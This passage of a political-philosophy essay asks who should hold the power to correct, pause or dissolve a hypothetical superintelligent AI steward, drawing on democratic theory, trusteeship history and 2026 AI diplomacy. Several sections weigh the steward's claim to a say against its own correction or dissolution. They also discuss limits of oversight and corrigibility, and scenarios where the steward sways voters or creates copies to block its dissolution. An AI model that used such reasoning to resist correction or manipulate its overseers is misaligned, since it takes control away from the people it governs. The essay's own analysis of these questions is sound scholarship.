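Her main example is a university hiring a lecturer. The whole department could choose, or a small committee, or a committee with outside experts, and each would be defensible. The candidates have the most at stake, but nobody thinks they should vote. The all-affected principle is often more useful for working out how to decide than who should decide, since whoever makes a decision should usually consider the people it affects. She thinks subjection is no better as a general test, because she may have the police keep an intruder out of her flat without giving him a vote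 on whether to let him in.

Valentini also draws on her own experience as an Italian living in Britain in 2016. Her exclusion from the Brexit referendum troubled her more than her exclusion from the American presidential election, although she thinks the election affected her more and the laws of both countries applied to her. One reason she suggests is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, while a worldwide vote for the American president was impracticable. The other is that Britain was changing the terms on which those residents had moved there. She argues that when the terms of a contract change, either all the parties should take part or the change should not affect the rights of those excluded.

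A farmer outside the key states may have borrowed money to build terraces because the steward guaranteed her water for twenty years. If three governments then correct the steward by cancelling the guarantee, she has the same complaint as the European residents. The governments should either give her a part in the decision or keep the guarantee. Valentini's approach also lets who gets a say depend on the steward's remit. A few specialists might be enough to correct a steward that only tracks asteroids, but not one that writes criminal law.

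Defenders of the two principles have reasonable replies. The farmer's reliance on a promise is an interest, and cancelling the promise affects it, so the all-affected principle can count it as long as interests include more than welfare. The intruder is subject to property law, and his claim is to a say in making that law, not in each use of it. The job candidates might have a claim to a say in the law on fair hiring, but not in who gets the post. In the last two replies, people get a say in the rules behind decisions rather than in each decision, and the distribution of keys is such a rule.

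Valentini is probably right that no formula will produce the correct electorate for every steward. But if the answer depends on balancing several values, it matters a great deal who balances them, and at the start that would be the keyholders. They could always conclude that stability favoured leaving the keys with them. Presuming that everyone takes part, and requiring keyholders to justify each exception in public, would keep most of the flexibility of her approach and make it harder to abuse.

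### Could anyone judge a superintelligence?

A critic might accept that billions of people have a stake in the steward but object that hardly any of them could judge it. On this view, corrections need something like what Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* calls "epistocracy", a regime in which those who know best rule.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a superintelligent AI much like a well-behaved steward. It tries to fulfil a limited mandate. Human institutions may override or dissolve it, and its authority lapses unless they periodically renew it. Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements.

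| Requirement | What goes wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow the reasons for its decisions | Structural; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Nobody can effectively contest what it does | Structural; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity, or deciding things at the lowest level that can handle them | Its successes keep widening its mandate | Structural; better design might help |
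| Resilience | Everything depends on one system | Structural; better design might help |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot evaluate its explanations | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility, or accepting correction | Nobody has shown how to secure it in so capable a system | Depends on technical progress |

Four of the six failures are structural, so they would persist however engineers built the system. Rost traces the worst of them to the assumption, rarely stated in political theory, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank knows more about money than a legislature does, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and replace her. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. With a superintelligence, they all weaken together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the superintelligence's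 performance independently.

One could object that Rost's requirements come from theories written for human governments, so a superintelligence was bound to fail them. He answers that existing institutions get varied results, and that central banks, for example, largely meet the accountability requirement. This shows that the test distinguishes between human institutions, but it doesn't show that the test is fair to an AI. His better reply is that each failure may reveal a gap in the theory instead of a fault in the arrangement, which he accepts may be true of legitimacy and non-domination.

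Rost's argument doesn't justify choosing five keys over five billion votes. If the steward's reasoning is beyond every human being, a minister in Paris is hardly better placed to follow it than a farmer in the delta. Expertise matters more on questions people can understand, such as whether hospitals could run for a month during a pause. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can assess its results, which would also make more of its subjects competent to judge it.

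### Knowing best and having the right to rule

Even real expertise does not by itself justify expert rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks any justification for giving experts authority must be one that all reasonable citizens could accept. Some of them could reasonably doubt that economists, for example, should have more votes. Anyone who rejects Estlund's requirement faces an awkward consequence, because if knowing best did confer a right to rule, the steward would have a better claim than any human keyholder.

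The economist Bryan Caplan, his opponent in that exchange, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfying answer than "because there are more of us". He has a point if a majority has only its size in its favour. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey give a further reason against extra votes for experts, which is that technical knowledge lets experts judge whether a policy will achieve its aim but doesn't make them better at understanding other people's interests or more inclined to serve them. Experts may still have great influence, as long as they get it by persuading voters.

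*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the same dispute over who should choose the values that AI systems follow. Reasonable people disagree about values, so no expert can simply prove that one set is correct. Democratic procedures are meant to fill that gap by giving everyone affected a say. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that these procedures also rest on contested values, such as the equality of votes, and that the values everyone can agree on may be too limited to guide a machine.

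They are also cautious about the claim that crowds decide well. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each is more likely than not to be right. With 10,001 independent voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is right 49 per cent of the time. Voters who all rely on the steward's own reports don't judge independently.

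Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for a democratic choice of values is that an AI's values can coerce its users. An assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Experts could therefore prevent coercion by making sure that people always have several differently aligned AIs to choose from. With a single worldwide steward, people would have no other AI to choose, so the democratic argument is stronger for it than for the products Steingrüber and Baum discuss. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation. For a correction to the steward, engineers might report what a proposed change would do and how likely it was to go wrong, and the public would decide whether to make it.

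### The people who built it

The developer's staff might claim a larger say because they know the system better than anyone, and because they belong to the organisation that made it. The first reason is the argument from expertise again, which supports listening to them but not giving them more votes. The second is a good reason for a say in how the company treats its workers, but a steward that governs everyone is no longer the company's internal business.

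Reserving even a modest share of the votes for employees would make individual votes very unequal. If 5,000 employees held 10 per cent of the votes and five billion other people shared the rest, each employee's vote would count more than 100,000 times as much as a non-employee's. Employees might also own shares in the company, which would give them a financial reason to keep the steward running.

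People who work on the steward have a strong claim to be heard because they may be the first to notice that something is wrong. They should be able to warn the public without their employer's permission, see a summary of what was done with the warning, and keep their jobs if they refuse to carry out a secret correction. With these protections, an engineer who discovered that three governments had altered the steward's advice could do more good by revealing the evidence than by casting extra votes.

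### An equal vote or a right to contest

Ordinary people could also have influence by means other than voting. Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, argues that people should have influence, which can be indirect, over any organisation that regularly or deeply affects their important interests. He also points out that a larger electorate can control more of the decisions that matter to its members, but each member's voice counts for less, and in a worldwide electorate it counts for almost nothing.

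Pettit (2004), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, describes an ideal of democracy with two sides, one electoral and one contestatory. Elections let people act together as a majority, while contestation lets even a single person challenge what those in power have done. Pettit's ideal of non-domination explains why contestation matters. A majority that can close the herders' schools whenever it likes dominates them, even if it never closes a school and even though the herders can vote. If one herder could take the decision to a tribunal and have it overturned, the majority could no longer close the schools at will.

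A right to contest would let the hundred dependants accept that they had lost the vote on the pause and still object that the pause cut off their medicine. The tribunal would only have to decide whether the pause deprived them of something they had a right to, not whether their stakes were 4 or 2.9.

A right to object does little without the power to enforce it. Rost describes a European "yellow card" procedure. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object to a draft law within eight weeks, the European Commission must review it but may then go ahead. When twelve parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012, the Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments. Fung reports a similar gap in a survey of international charities, whose leaders thought they should answer to the people they helped, among others, but said they answered mainly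 to donors and board members. A tribunal for the steward would therefore need its own key, which could block a correction but not make one.

Contestation can't replace voting, though. People use it to challenge decisions that others have made, so the herders could use it to save a school but not to change the steward's purpose. Someone would also have to appoint judges to decide which objections to uphold. If the five governments kept control of the steward's goals and everyone else could only object, their position would still resemble the happy servant's. Everyone should have a vote on the basic rules, and anyone threatened by a particular correction should also be able to contest it.

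### Stopping and directing

The steward's subjects may also have a better claim to stop it than to direct it. Directing it means deciding how other people will live, while stopping it seems to mean only refusing its rule. Stopping it also takes less knowledge. If their claim to stop it is stronger, many more people should be able to start a pause than to change the steward's goals.

The argument is sound for a refusal that affects only those who make it, such as a village leaving the steward's water scheme. It is weaker for a worldwide pause, which would leave the hundred dependants without medicine whether or not they had agreed. A group that can stop the steward whenever it likes can also direct it, by threatening a pause unless its goals change. The argument is weaker still for dissolution, a form of stopping that nobody can easily undo, so a small group has no special claim to impose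 it.

A wide right to stop the steward therefore needs limits. If any one of five billion voters could start a pause, and one in a million did so each year, there would be about fourteen pauses a day. Requiring a petition with a high threshold would avoid that. A pause could block new decisions while leaving the wells and hospitals running. It could also end automatically unless a majority voted to extend it, so that a minority could interrupt the steward but not prolong the pause to force concessions from everyone else.

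Wide participation also takes time. Valentini observes that a large and divided department may reach a stalemate over an appointment that a small committee could settle quickly. A delay in correcting a steward could kill people. Suppose a fault in its control of medicines is killing 1,000 people a day. If the keyholders could pause the steward in two days and a worldwide vote would take sixty, waiting for the vote would lead to 58,000 more deaths.

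Acting quickly can also do harm, because the alarm may be false. If a pause itself causes 200 deaths a day, pausing at once saves lives on average only when the chance that the fault is real is greater than one in five. A small group could reasonably make that judgement in an emergency, but it should not also decide what happens next. Rost notes that a Roman dictator held emergency power for at most six months and was supposed to preserve the constitution, not change it. Modern emergency powers have often continued after the emergency ended.

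The same division would work for the keys. A few keyholders could still pause the steward for sixty days, but making lasting changes to its goals or dissolving it would require a vote of everyone it governs. The five governments could still act almost as quickly in a crisis, but they could no longer redirect a river by themselves.

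## AI subjects and the steward's own claim

A worldwide vote on the steward might have to include voters who are not human. A world advanced enough to have a steward could also contain billions of other AI systems subject to its rules, and the steward itself might have something to lose from a correction. The all-affected and all-subjected principles both refer to "everyone", and most of their defenders take this to mean people without saying why.

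### Interests, agency and relation

In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper in Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that both principles are incomplete because far too many things are affected by decisions or subject to them. A new dam affects a river and the viruses in it, but nobody would give either a vote. A member of the demos must also have interests that matter politically for its own sake and be able to act as a political agent. Members need not be human, since municipalities and companies already belong to some democratic associations.

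Suppose an AI system keeps a port's accounts. The steward allocates the system's computing time, decides whether anyone may copy it, and can delete it. The system easily passes the test of relation, because the steward's decisions affect it about as deeply as any decision could. If the steward's law requires it to report fraud, it is also subject to that law.

The bookkeeper's interests are much harder to judge. It has a goal, but Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg point out that even a virus is organised towards an end. They think only psychological interests, which require a mind, can justify a say. Some philosophers would also require autonomy, the capacity to form and pursue a plan of life. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg find this too strict, because it implies that young children's interests don't deserve political concern. They require consciousness instead, so the bookkeeper's interests count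 if things can feel good or bad to it.

Nobody knows how to find out whether an AI system is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" and observes that it is easier to tell which systems look like moral patients than which ones are. Asking a system would not help much. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), companies may train their systems to deny having experiences, while a system without experiences might claim rights because doing so was useful to it.

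Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that consciousness may also be the wrong thing to look for. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that people are equal citizens because they have a sense of justice and can form and pursue a conception of the good. Neither power requires feelings, they argue, so a machine that felt nothing could still be a person with claims on society. They doubt that present systems have these powers and expect that engineers would have to build them in deliberately. An advantage of their account is that behaviour can give evidence of both powers, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that nothing can go well or badly for a thing without feelings. They also don't think artificial persons should automatically have the same rights as human beings, so even an AI bookkeeper that qualified as a person might be owed something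 other than an ordinary vote.

The test of agency depends on what it takes to be subject to law. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg consider three conditions. Legal personality is the easiest to meet, since India and New Zealand have given it to rivers. The second is the ability to comply with the law, which a river lacks and a capable AI bookkeeper presumably has. The most demanding is the ability to recognise the law as legitimate. Someone obeying a law may look much like someone staying back from a cliff, but may be obeying because they accept the law's authority. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg were unsure whether any AI would ever be able to make that moral judgement. A superintelligence could surely discuss legitimacy better than most voters, but whether it would believe its own conclusions is part of the same dispute about minds.

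Suppose all the beings in the table below live under the steward and so pass the test of relation. The table uses consciousness as the test of interests.

| Being | Interests that matter | Political agency | What the tests support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | A vote |
| Young child | Yes | Not yet | Concern for her interests now, a vote later |
| Pig | Yes | No | Concern for its interests |
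| AI that feels pain but cannot follow laws | Yes | No | Concern for its interests |
| AI that reasons about laws but feels nothing | No, though Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would object | Probably | No vote, unless they are right |
| Faithful emulation of a human brain | Probably | Yes | Probably a vote |

Children and animals show that a government can owe concern to beings that don't vote. A six-year-old may live with the results of a dissolution for longer than any of the voters. Adults refuse her a ballot because she can't yet judge the question, but they expect parents and courts to protect her, and she will vote when she grows up. An animal will never vote, and people's concern for it often does it little good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that hardly anyone denies that pigs are sentient, yet pigs gain almost nothing from this agreement. Both children and animals might have proxies.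 Arrhenius, in another paper in Bowman's collection, imagines "guardian angels" who vote in the interests of people not yet born. But neither comparison justifies excluding an emulated brain as capable as an adult's, because it could already judge the question for itself.

### The steward's claim

Now suppose that the steward itself has interests that matter. A correction might then affect it more than it affected any human being.

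1. Anyone whose important interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. The steward has interests that matter for its own sake.
3. A correction may replace its goals, and a dissolution may end its existence along with its rule.
4. So the steward should have a say in both.

The all-subjected principle supports the same conclusion, since a correction is in effect an order to the steward. Correction may even be worse than coercion, because a prisoner can go on disagreeing with her guards, while a steward whose goals the keyholders have rewritten may no longer want to disagree.

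Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a comparable wrong using the example of Emma, a hypothetical emulation of a human brain. A company deceives, monitors and reshapes her until she is safe to sell. Laws and contracts govern her life, but she may not vote, own property or even develop political opinions. Bradley and Saad argue that this plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents like her have a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements they live under. The steward could make much the same complaint about its keyholders, although unlike Emma, who has no power over anyone, it has a great deal.

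The traditional answer is that no one should judge their own case. This is a good reason to deny the steward a veto, but a weaker reason to deny it one vote among billions. Farmers who vote on how to manage their own river also judge their own case, and the all-affected principle gives them a vote because they have something at stake.

A better answer is that an officeholder has no right to the office. A president who loses an election may be miserable, but the voters have not wronged her, and they did not have to weigh her wish to stay. She may vote in that election, but only as a citizen. By the same reasoning, the steward's wish to go on governing gives it no claim.

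However, losing an election doesn't kill a president or alter her convictions, so the comparison works only if the steward also survives losing its office. People could dissolve the steward without deleting it, by taking away its powers and storing it safely. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) recommends keeping enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. It adds that AIs restricted for public safety may be owed compensation, which could wait until the danger had passed. Keyholders who disliked the steward's goals could appoint a successor with better ones and retire the old steward intact. That would be more like an election than rewriting the steward's mind would, though it might take too long in an emergency.

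Sometimes no mild correction would be available. Keyholders might then argue that wronging one steward is a lesser evil than leaving billions of people under a harmful government. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of such arguments because many atrocities harmed outsiders for the benefit of insiders. Their suspicion is a good reason to choose the least destructive correction that would work, but hardly a reason to make correction impossible, since the steward's subjects have interests too and, unlike the steward, did not acquire power over everyone else.

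### A vote may be safer than a voice

An obvious compromise is to hear the steward but give it no vote. Voice is a weaker right than a vote for a human minority, but it may be the more dangerous one to give a steward. A speech by a superintelligence might change a billion votes, while its own single, equal vote would almost never change the result. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone without similar AI help into almost anything. They suggest that a person's consent to a deal with such a system might count only if she had a qualified AI adviser.

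The steward could still have a hearing if someone else spoke for it. Bostrom and Shulman already want the largest AI organisations to appoint a person to represent the interests of digital minds. An advocate could write down the steward's objections, to be published beside a reply from advisers the steward does not control. Some risk would remain, since the steward might persuade its advocate, but voters would have time to examine the arguments.

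The steward's vote would also stop being harmless if people weighted votes by stake. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more well-being out of the same resources than any human does. Suppose five billion people, each with a stake of 1, split 60 to 40 in favour of dissolution, a margin of one billion. A steward with a stake of more than one billion could reverse the result with its own vote. Nobody could check that stake without relying on the steward's account of its own inner life, which is another reason for equal votes on dissolution.

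Perhaps people could avoid the problem by building a steward that doesn't mind being corrected. Bostrom and colleagues think an AI with human-level intelligence might have no interest in avoiding what would be enslavement for a human. *Futures with Digital Minds* also mentions minds that don't care about being switched off or about taking part in politics. Bradley and Saad object that consent means little when engineers have produced it, because the mind could not have consented to the training that made it willing. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so it may have no natural character for them to respect.

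Shulman and Bostrom have the stronger argument in this exchange when the preference concerns power. We admire human rulers who leave office without resentment, and building a steward with the same disposition does not seem insulting. Building it to be indifferent to its own suffering would be much harder to defend.

### Ten billion new voters

A single steward with an enormous stake is a problem only if votes are weighted, whereas ordinary digital minds would be a problem if votes are equal, because there could be so many of them. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these two possibilities. The distinction matters here because the remedy for one problem makes the other worse.

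Suppose that ten billion digital minds and all eight billion humans, babies included, have one vote each. The digital minds would hold 56 per cent of the votes, so together they could block a dissolution that every human supported. If there were enough computers, a single mind that doubled its numbers every day would pass ten billion in 34 days. Copies could also decide a close vote long before they were a majority. If humans favoured the dissolution by 52 to 48 per cent, just over 320 million copies voting against it would defeat it.

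Bostrom and colleagues argue that a democracy in this position would have three options:

1. It could deny equal votes to some persons, including digital minds equivalent to human beings.
2. It could restrict the creation of new minds that would qualify for a vote.
3. It could accept that political power goes to whoever is able and willing to pay for the most copies.

The last option keeps political equality only in name. Denying equal votes looks like plain discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom test this by asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans who could copy themselves. We probably would. If a billionaire could produce a million adult duplicates of himself before an election, few people would think that each duplicate should have a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that he might have to share his own vote with them. Their principle that two beings with the same functions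 and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of, does not rule this out because, as they explain, equal moral status need not mean equal treatment in every respect.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a general version of this rule, in which voting rights pass down through families. Ten billion copies of one voter would share one vote. But the rule also applies to biological children. If two parents split their two votes evenly with their children, an only child gets two thirds of a vote and a child with three siblings gets one third. A company has no vote to share, so a mind it made would apparently get no vote. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson to give faster minds more votes, which would stop people from running huge numbers of slow, cheap copies. But if votes rose in proportion to speed, about eight million minds running a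 thousand times faster than ours could have as many votes as all of humanity.

Restricting the creation of minds is fairer to the minds that already exist, but the restriction has to be enforced. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to monitor any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. The steward would be the obvious inspector, but it would also have the most to gain from creating a few billion voters who supported it. Closing the electoral register a year before each vote wouldn't stop a steward that had planned ahead. Humans would therefore need their own count of digital minds. Even an honest count could be disputed, because, as *Futures with Digital Minds* notes, it is unclear whether parallel instances of one program are separate minds.

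A guaranteed minimum for human beings would be a further safeguard, but it is harder to set for votes than for wealth. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that if digital minds made the world astronomically rich, 0.01 per cent of its resources could give human beings most of the benefit of having everything. The same share of votes would not protect them in an election, so they would need a reserved power, such as the right to dissolve the steward by a majority vote of humans alone.

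Digital minds could have other rights before anyone settled whether they should vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them, but warns that some rights could make it easier for AIs to take over. It seems sensible to begin with protection from abuse and be slower about votes, mainly because wrongly granting the vote would be harder to correct than wrongly withholding it. People could later grant a vote they had wrongly withheld, although too late for any mind deleted in the meantime, but if they wrongly gave the vote to ten billion copies, the copies could vote against its removal.

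## People in states without keys

About 6.3 billion people live outside the five states with keys. Unlike digital minds, which may never want a vote, many of these people would surely want a say over a steward that governs them. Both principles support their claim. They need not all take part in person, because others could represent them in one of four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who authorizes the representative | Who can remove them | When interests conflict |
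|---|---|---|---|
| Key states act as trustees for everyone | Whoever handed out the keys | At most, the key states' own citizens | The trustees decide, and may favour their own people |
| Other governments take part | Each country's citizens, if they elect its government | The same citizens | Governments bargain, and minorities depend on their own government |
| Individuals elect delegates across borders | Voters of any nationality | The same voters | Delegates vote, and small groups may lose |
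| People petition, get a hearing and receive reasons | The petitioners, who speak for themselves or pick a spokesman | The petitioners | The keyholders decide but must explain themselves |

### Trustees whom nobody chose

Keyholders could say that they hold the keys on behalf of all humanity. British politicians made a similar claim in 1765, when Parliament taxed the American colonies through the Stamp Act although the colonists elected none of its members. Thomas Whately, the Treasury secretary who drafted the Act, pointed out that nine tenths of the people in Britain had no vote either. He argued that Parliament represented them "virtually", and represented Boston in the same way as Manchester, because each member was supposed to consider the good of all British subjects.

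Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, pointed out that an English voter who supported a tax on his voteless neighbours would have to pay it himself, whereas a tax on Americans would cost him nothing and might reduce his own taxes. James Otis of Massachusetts replied that if Manchester had no members of Parliament, it ought to have some.

In 1792 the politician Edmund Burke gave the best-known definition of virtual representation. He wrote that people have it when those who act in their name share their interests and feelings, even though the people did not choose them. He thought such representatives could sometimes be better than elected ones. But he also thought virtual representation would not last unless some of the people it covered had real representatives, and he was writing in support of giving the vote to Irish Catholics, who did not have it. In 1775 he had mocked the idea that virtual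 representation could reach across the Atlantic to the American colonies when it had not been enough even for Wales.

One test of the keyholders, based on Dulany's objection, is whether a correction would also apply to their own citizens. If the steward's disease control were failing everywhere, three governments that repaired it to protect their own people would protect Indonesians too. If they moved a river's water from the plain to the delta, nobody in their own countries would lose any water. Trusteeship is therefore most credible for faults that threaten everyone alike. Requiring every correction to bind the key states as well would help a little, but a worldwide tax on methane from flooded rice fields could ruin a farmer in the delta while people in Paris hardly noticed it.

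### Supervised trustees

The League of Nations tried to hold trustees accountable. After the First World War it placed former German colonies and Ottoman provinces under the rule of member states, called mandatories, which were supposed to govern them as a "sacred trust of civilization". A Permanent Mandates Commission in Geneva examined the mandatories' reports.

The inhabitants had no right of petition until the League's Council introduced one in January 1923. According to the International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956), the Commission thought that hearing petitioners in person would sometimes be useful, or even indispensable, for finding out whether a complaint was well founded. The Council consulted the mandatories, all of which objected. In 1927 it left the procedure unchanged, and the Commission never heard a petitioner.

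In 1928, 7,982 Samoan men petitioned against the government of New Zealand, which held the mandate for Western Samoa. Olaf Nelson, a merchant who claimed to represent more than nine tenths of Samoans, went to Geneva to support the petition. Press Association's *Samoan Mandate* reported that he had "no standing" to be heard. Sir George Richardson, who had just finished governing the islands, was to attend the Commission's discussion. The Commission took the matter seriously, and its report, reprinted in *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods*, mentions several sittings and a detailed study of an official inquiry that New Zealand had forwarded. Nelson (1928) records in *Samoa at Geneva* that the Commission concluded the petitioners had substantiated no charge of any importance. It may have been right, but it had heard only New Zealand's side in person.

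Nelson argued that even annexation would have been better than a mandate, because annexed people at least become citizens of the country that rules them. He was too hopeful about annexation, since France annexed Algeria and then denied most of its Muslims an equal vote for more than a century. But his complaint applies well to the five keys, because only French citizens can vote against a French president who misuses a key, even if the misuse changes the lives of people in Samoa.

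Removing a trustee was even harder. South Africa, which administered South West Africa under a League mandate, refused after 1950 to forward petitions to the United Nations, which had taken over the League's supervisory role. A UN committee began accepting petitions directly, and in 1956 the Court held by eight votes to five that the General Assembly could let the committee hear petitioners in person as well. The Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, but South Africa stayed until the territory became independent as Namibia in 1990. A body supervising the keyholders would have the same difficulty removing one unless it could disable their keys.

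### What petitions achieved

The United Nations gave eleven territories, most of them former mandates, a stronger system. Its Charter made self-government or independence the goal, and its Trusteeship Council could send missions to inspect conditions. According to a United Nations yearbook for 1959, the Council considered petitions on general questions alongside each territory's annual report and any recent mission's findings. UN Photo's *U.N. Trusteeship Mission Visits British Cameroons* lists complaints there about lost land, low wages, high prices, poor schools and slow progress.

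The governments that petitioners complained about still greatly influenced the answers. In a United Nations record of the Council's petitions committee, petitioners allege racial discrimination in hotels and clubs. El Salvador's delegate wondered whether they knew the regulations, "as explained in the Administering Authority's written observations". He might have been right about the regulations, but petitioners usually complain about how officials and businesses treat them, which can't be learned from the text of a regulation.

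Scartozzi (2017), in *Decolonizing One Petition at the Time*, describes petitioning in the UN General Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with colonies. He says more than 80 territories, with 750 million people, gained independence under the Committee's guidance, and he credits this partly to petitions and hearings. His own account suggests that votes mattered more. Portugal refused to report on its African colonies, and for three sessions Western opposition defeated a proposal to study the duties of new members like Portugal. The proposal passed once former colonies and the Soviet bloc had a majority. Former colonies could now also vote to hear petitioners, so in 1961 the Committee agreed by 78 votes to 5 to hear those from Portugal's territories, despite objections from France, Portugal and the United Kingdom.

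Even then, a hearing did not free anyone. Portugal kept its African colonies until a revolution at home in 1974, after more than a decade of colonial war. Petitions could not force a ruler to leave, but they put facts on record that the ruling power had left out and gave sympathetic governments something to act on.

People in the delta should have a right to petition the keyholders, and the League's mistakes suggest how to design it. Petitions should not pass through the government that petitioners are complaining about. Petitioners should get a hearing whenever the other side does, and someone independent should check the disputed facts. The keyholders should have to publish their reasons by a fixed date, and those reasons should address the actual complaint. If a farmer has to give up her harvest, for example, they should explain why it was hers, not just say that "the correction serves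 humanity as a whole."

If one in 10,000 people outside the key states petitioned each year, the keyholders would receive more than 1,700 petitions a day. Only an AI could read that many quickly. It would have to be some system other than the steward, because otherwise the steward would decide which complaints about itself reached a human.

Travel is an easier problem to solve. Scartozzi found that petitioners still had to appear in New York, which most inhabitants of the 17 remaining territories could not afford. Many of those who came represented associations already based in the United States, and some told him that member states had paid their fares. Video hearings would make the trip unnecessary, though petitioners would still need protection from governments that disliked what they said.

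### A key for the other governments

The simplest way to give states without keys more than a hearing is to let their governments take part. The UN has 193 members, so 188 governments have no key in the illustration. They could hold a sixth key jointly and vote on how to use it.

A sixth key, shared by the 188 governments without one, would change little if any three keys were still enough for a correction. It would give three quarters of humanity a sixth of the voting power, and any three of the original five keyholders could still correct the steward without the shared key. If instead every lasting change needed the shared key and two others, the 188 governments could stop anyone from moving the river. They still could not start a correction alone, and if they failed to agree, a harmful steward might stay as it was.

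Citizens authorize these governments and can remove them, at least in countries with free elections. But each government would represent its whole country, and might give up the herders' schools in exchange for cheaper electricity in the capital. Any system of voting by states also raises the questions of whether all 188 governments should have equal votes and what to do about those that nobody elected.

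Independence from the states that hold keys may be just as hard to secure. A government that relies on one of them for chips, loans or defence can lose a great deal by voting against that state's wishes. A secret ballot would protect the government from punishment, but its citizens could not see how it voted and would lose their main means of controlling it.

### Who takes part in AI diplomacy in 2026

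Current AI diplomacy shows both problems on a smaller scale. No steward exists, and none of the bodies involved holds a key to one.

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries, all rich, took part in every one, and 118 took part in none. Those 118 now have more places to speak. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all its members. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked at the opening for wider access for the billions of people AI has left out.

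Campaigners wanted more than access. For the same meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) argued that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy", because American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity and poorer countries supply labour, minerals and water without a say. They made five demands:

- an end to the extraction of labour and resources for AI;
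- international duties that vary with each country's responsibility and means;
- accountability for companies throughout the supply chain;
- fairer rules for data;
- investment in publicly owned computing power.

Most of these demands concern how the burdens and benefits of AI are shared. The last relates most directly to control, because states with their own computing power could at least run AI advisers that no key-holding state had built, though this would not give them power over anyone else's AI.

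A second new forum is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia among the 29 countries that signed in July. Ten signatories were African, twelve were Asian, and Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela joined from Latin America, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members, a fifth of the UN's membership, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first to approve the agreement. An opinion piece on a Chinese state website, *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), claims that the organization gives poorer countries "a genuine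 seat at the drafting table". That may be true, but the organization isn't fully operating yet, and its stated priorities are cooperation and help building AI capacity. A seat there would not let Indonesia stop a dangerous system in another country.

Members don't all want the same thing from governance either. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, warning against regulating "at the very beginning", before poorer countries have had a chance to benefit. Governments that shared a key to the steward would have the same disagreement.

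The talks closest to the subject of correction include only two governments. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said later talks could cover how to respond to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would also share testing methods. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had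 agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The 191 UN members other than the United States and China could benefit from these arrangements, since an uncontrolled AI would threaten them too. The two governments are plausible virtual representatives of those states on the shared danger, but much less so on how to divide the burden of containing it. China says it wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance, but the UN has no part in the incident channel as the White House described it.

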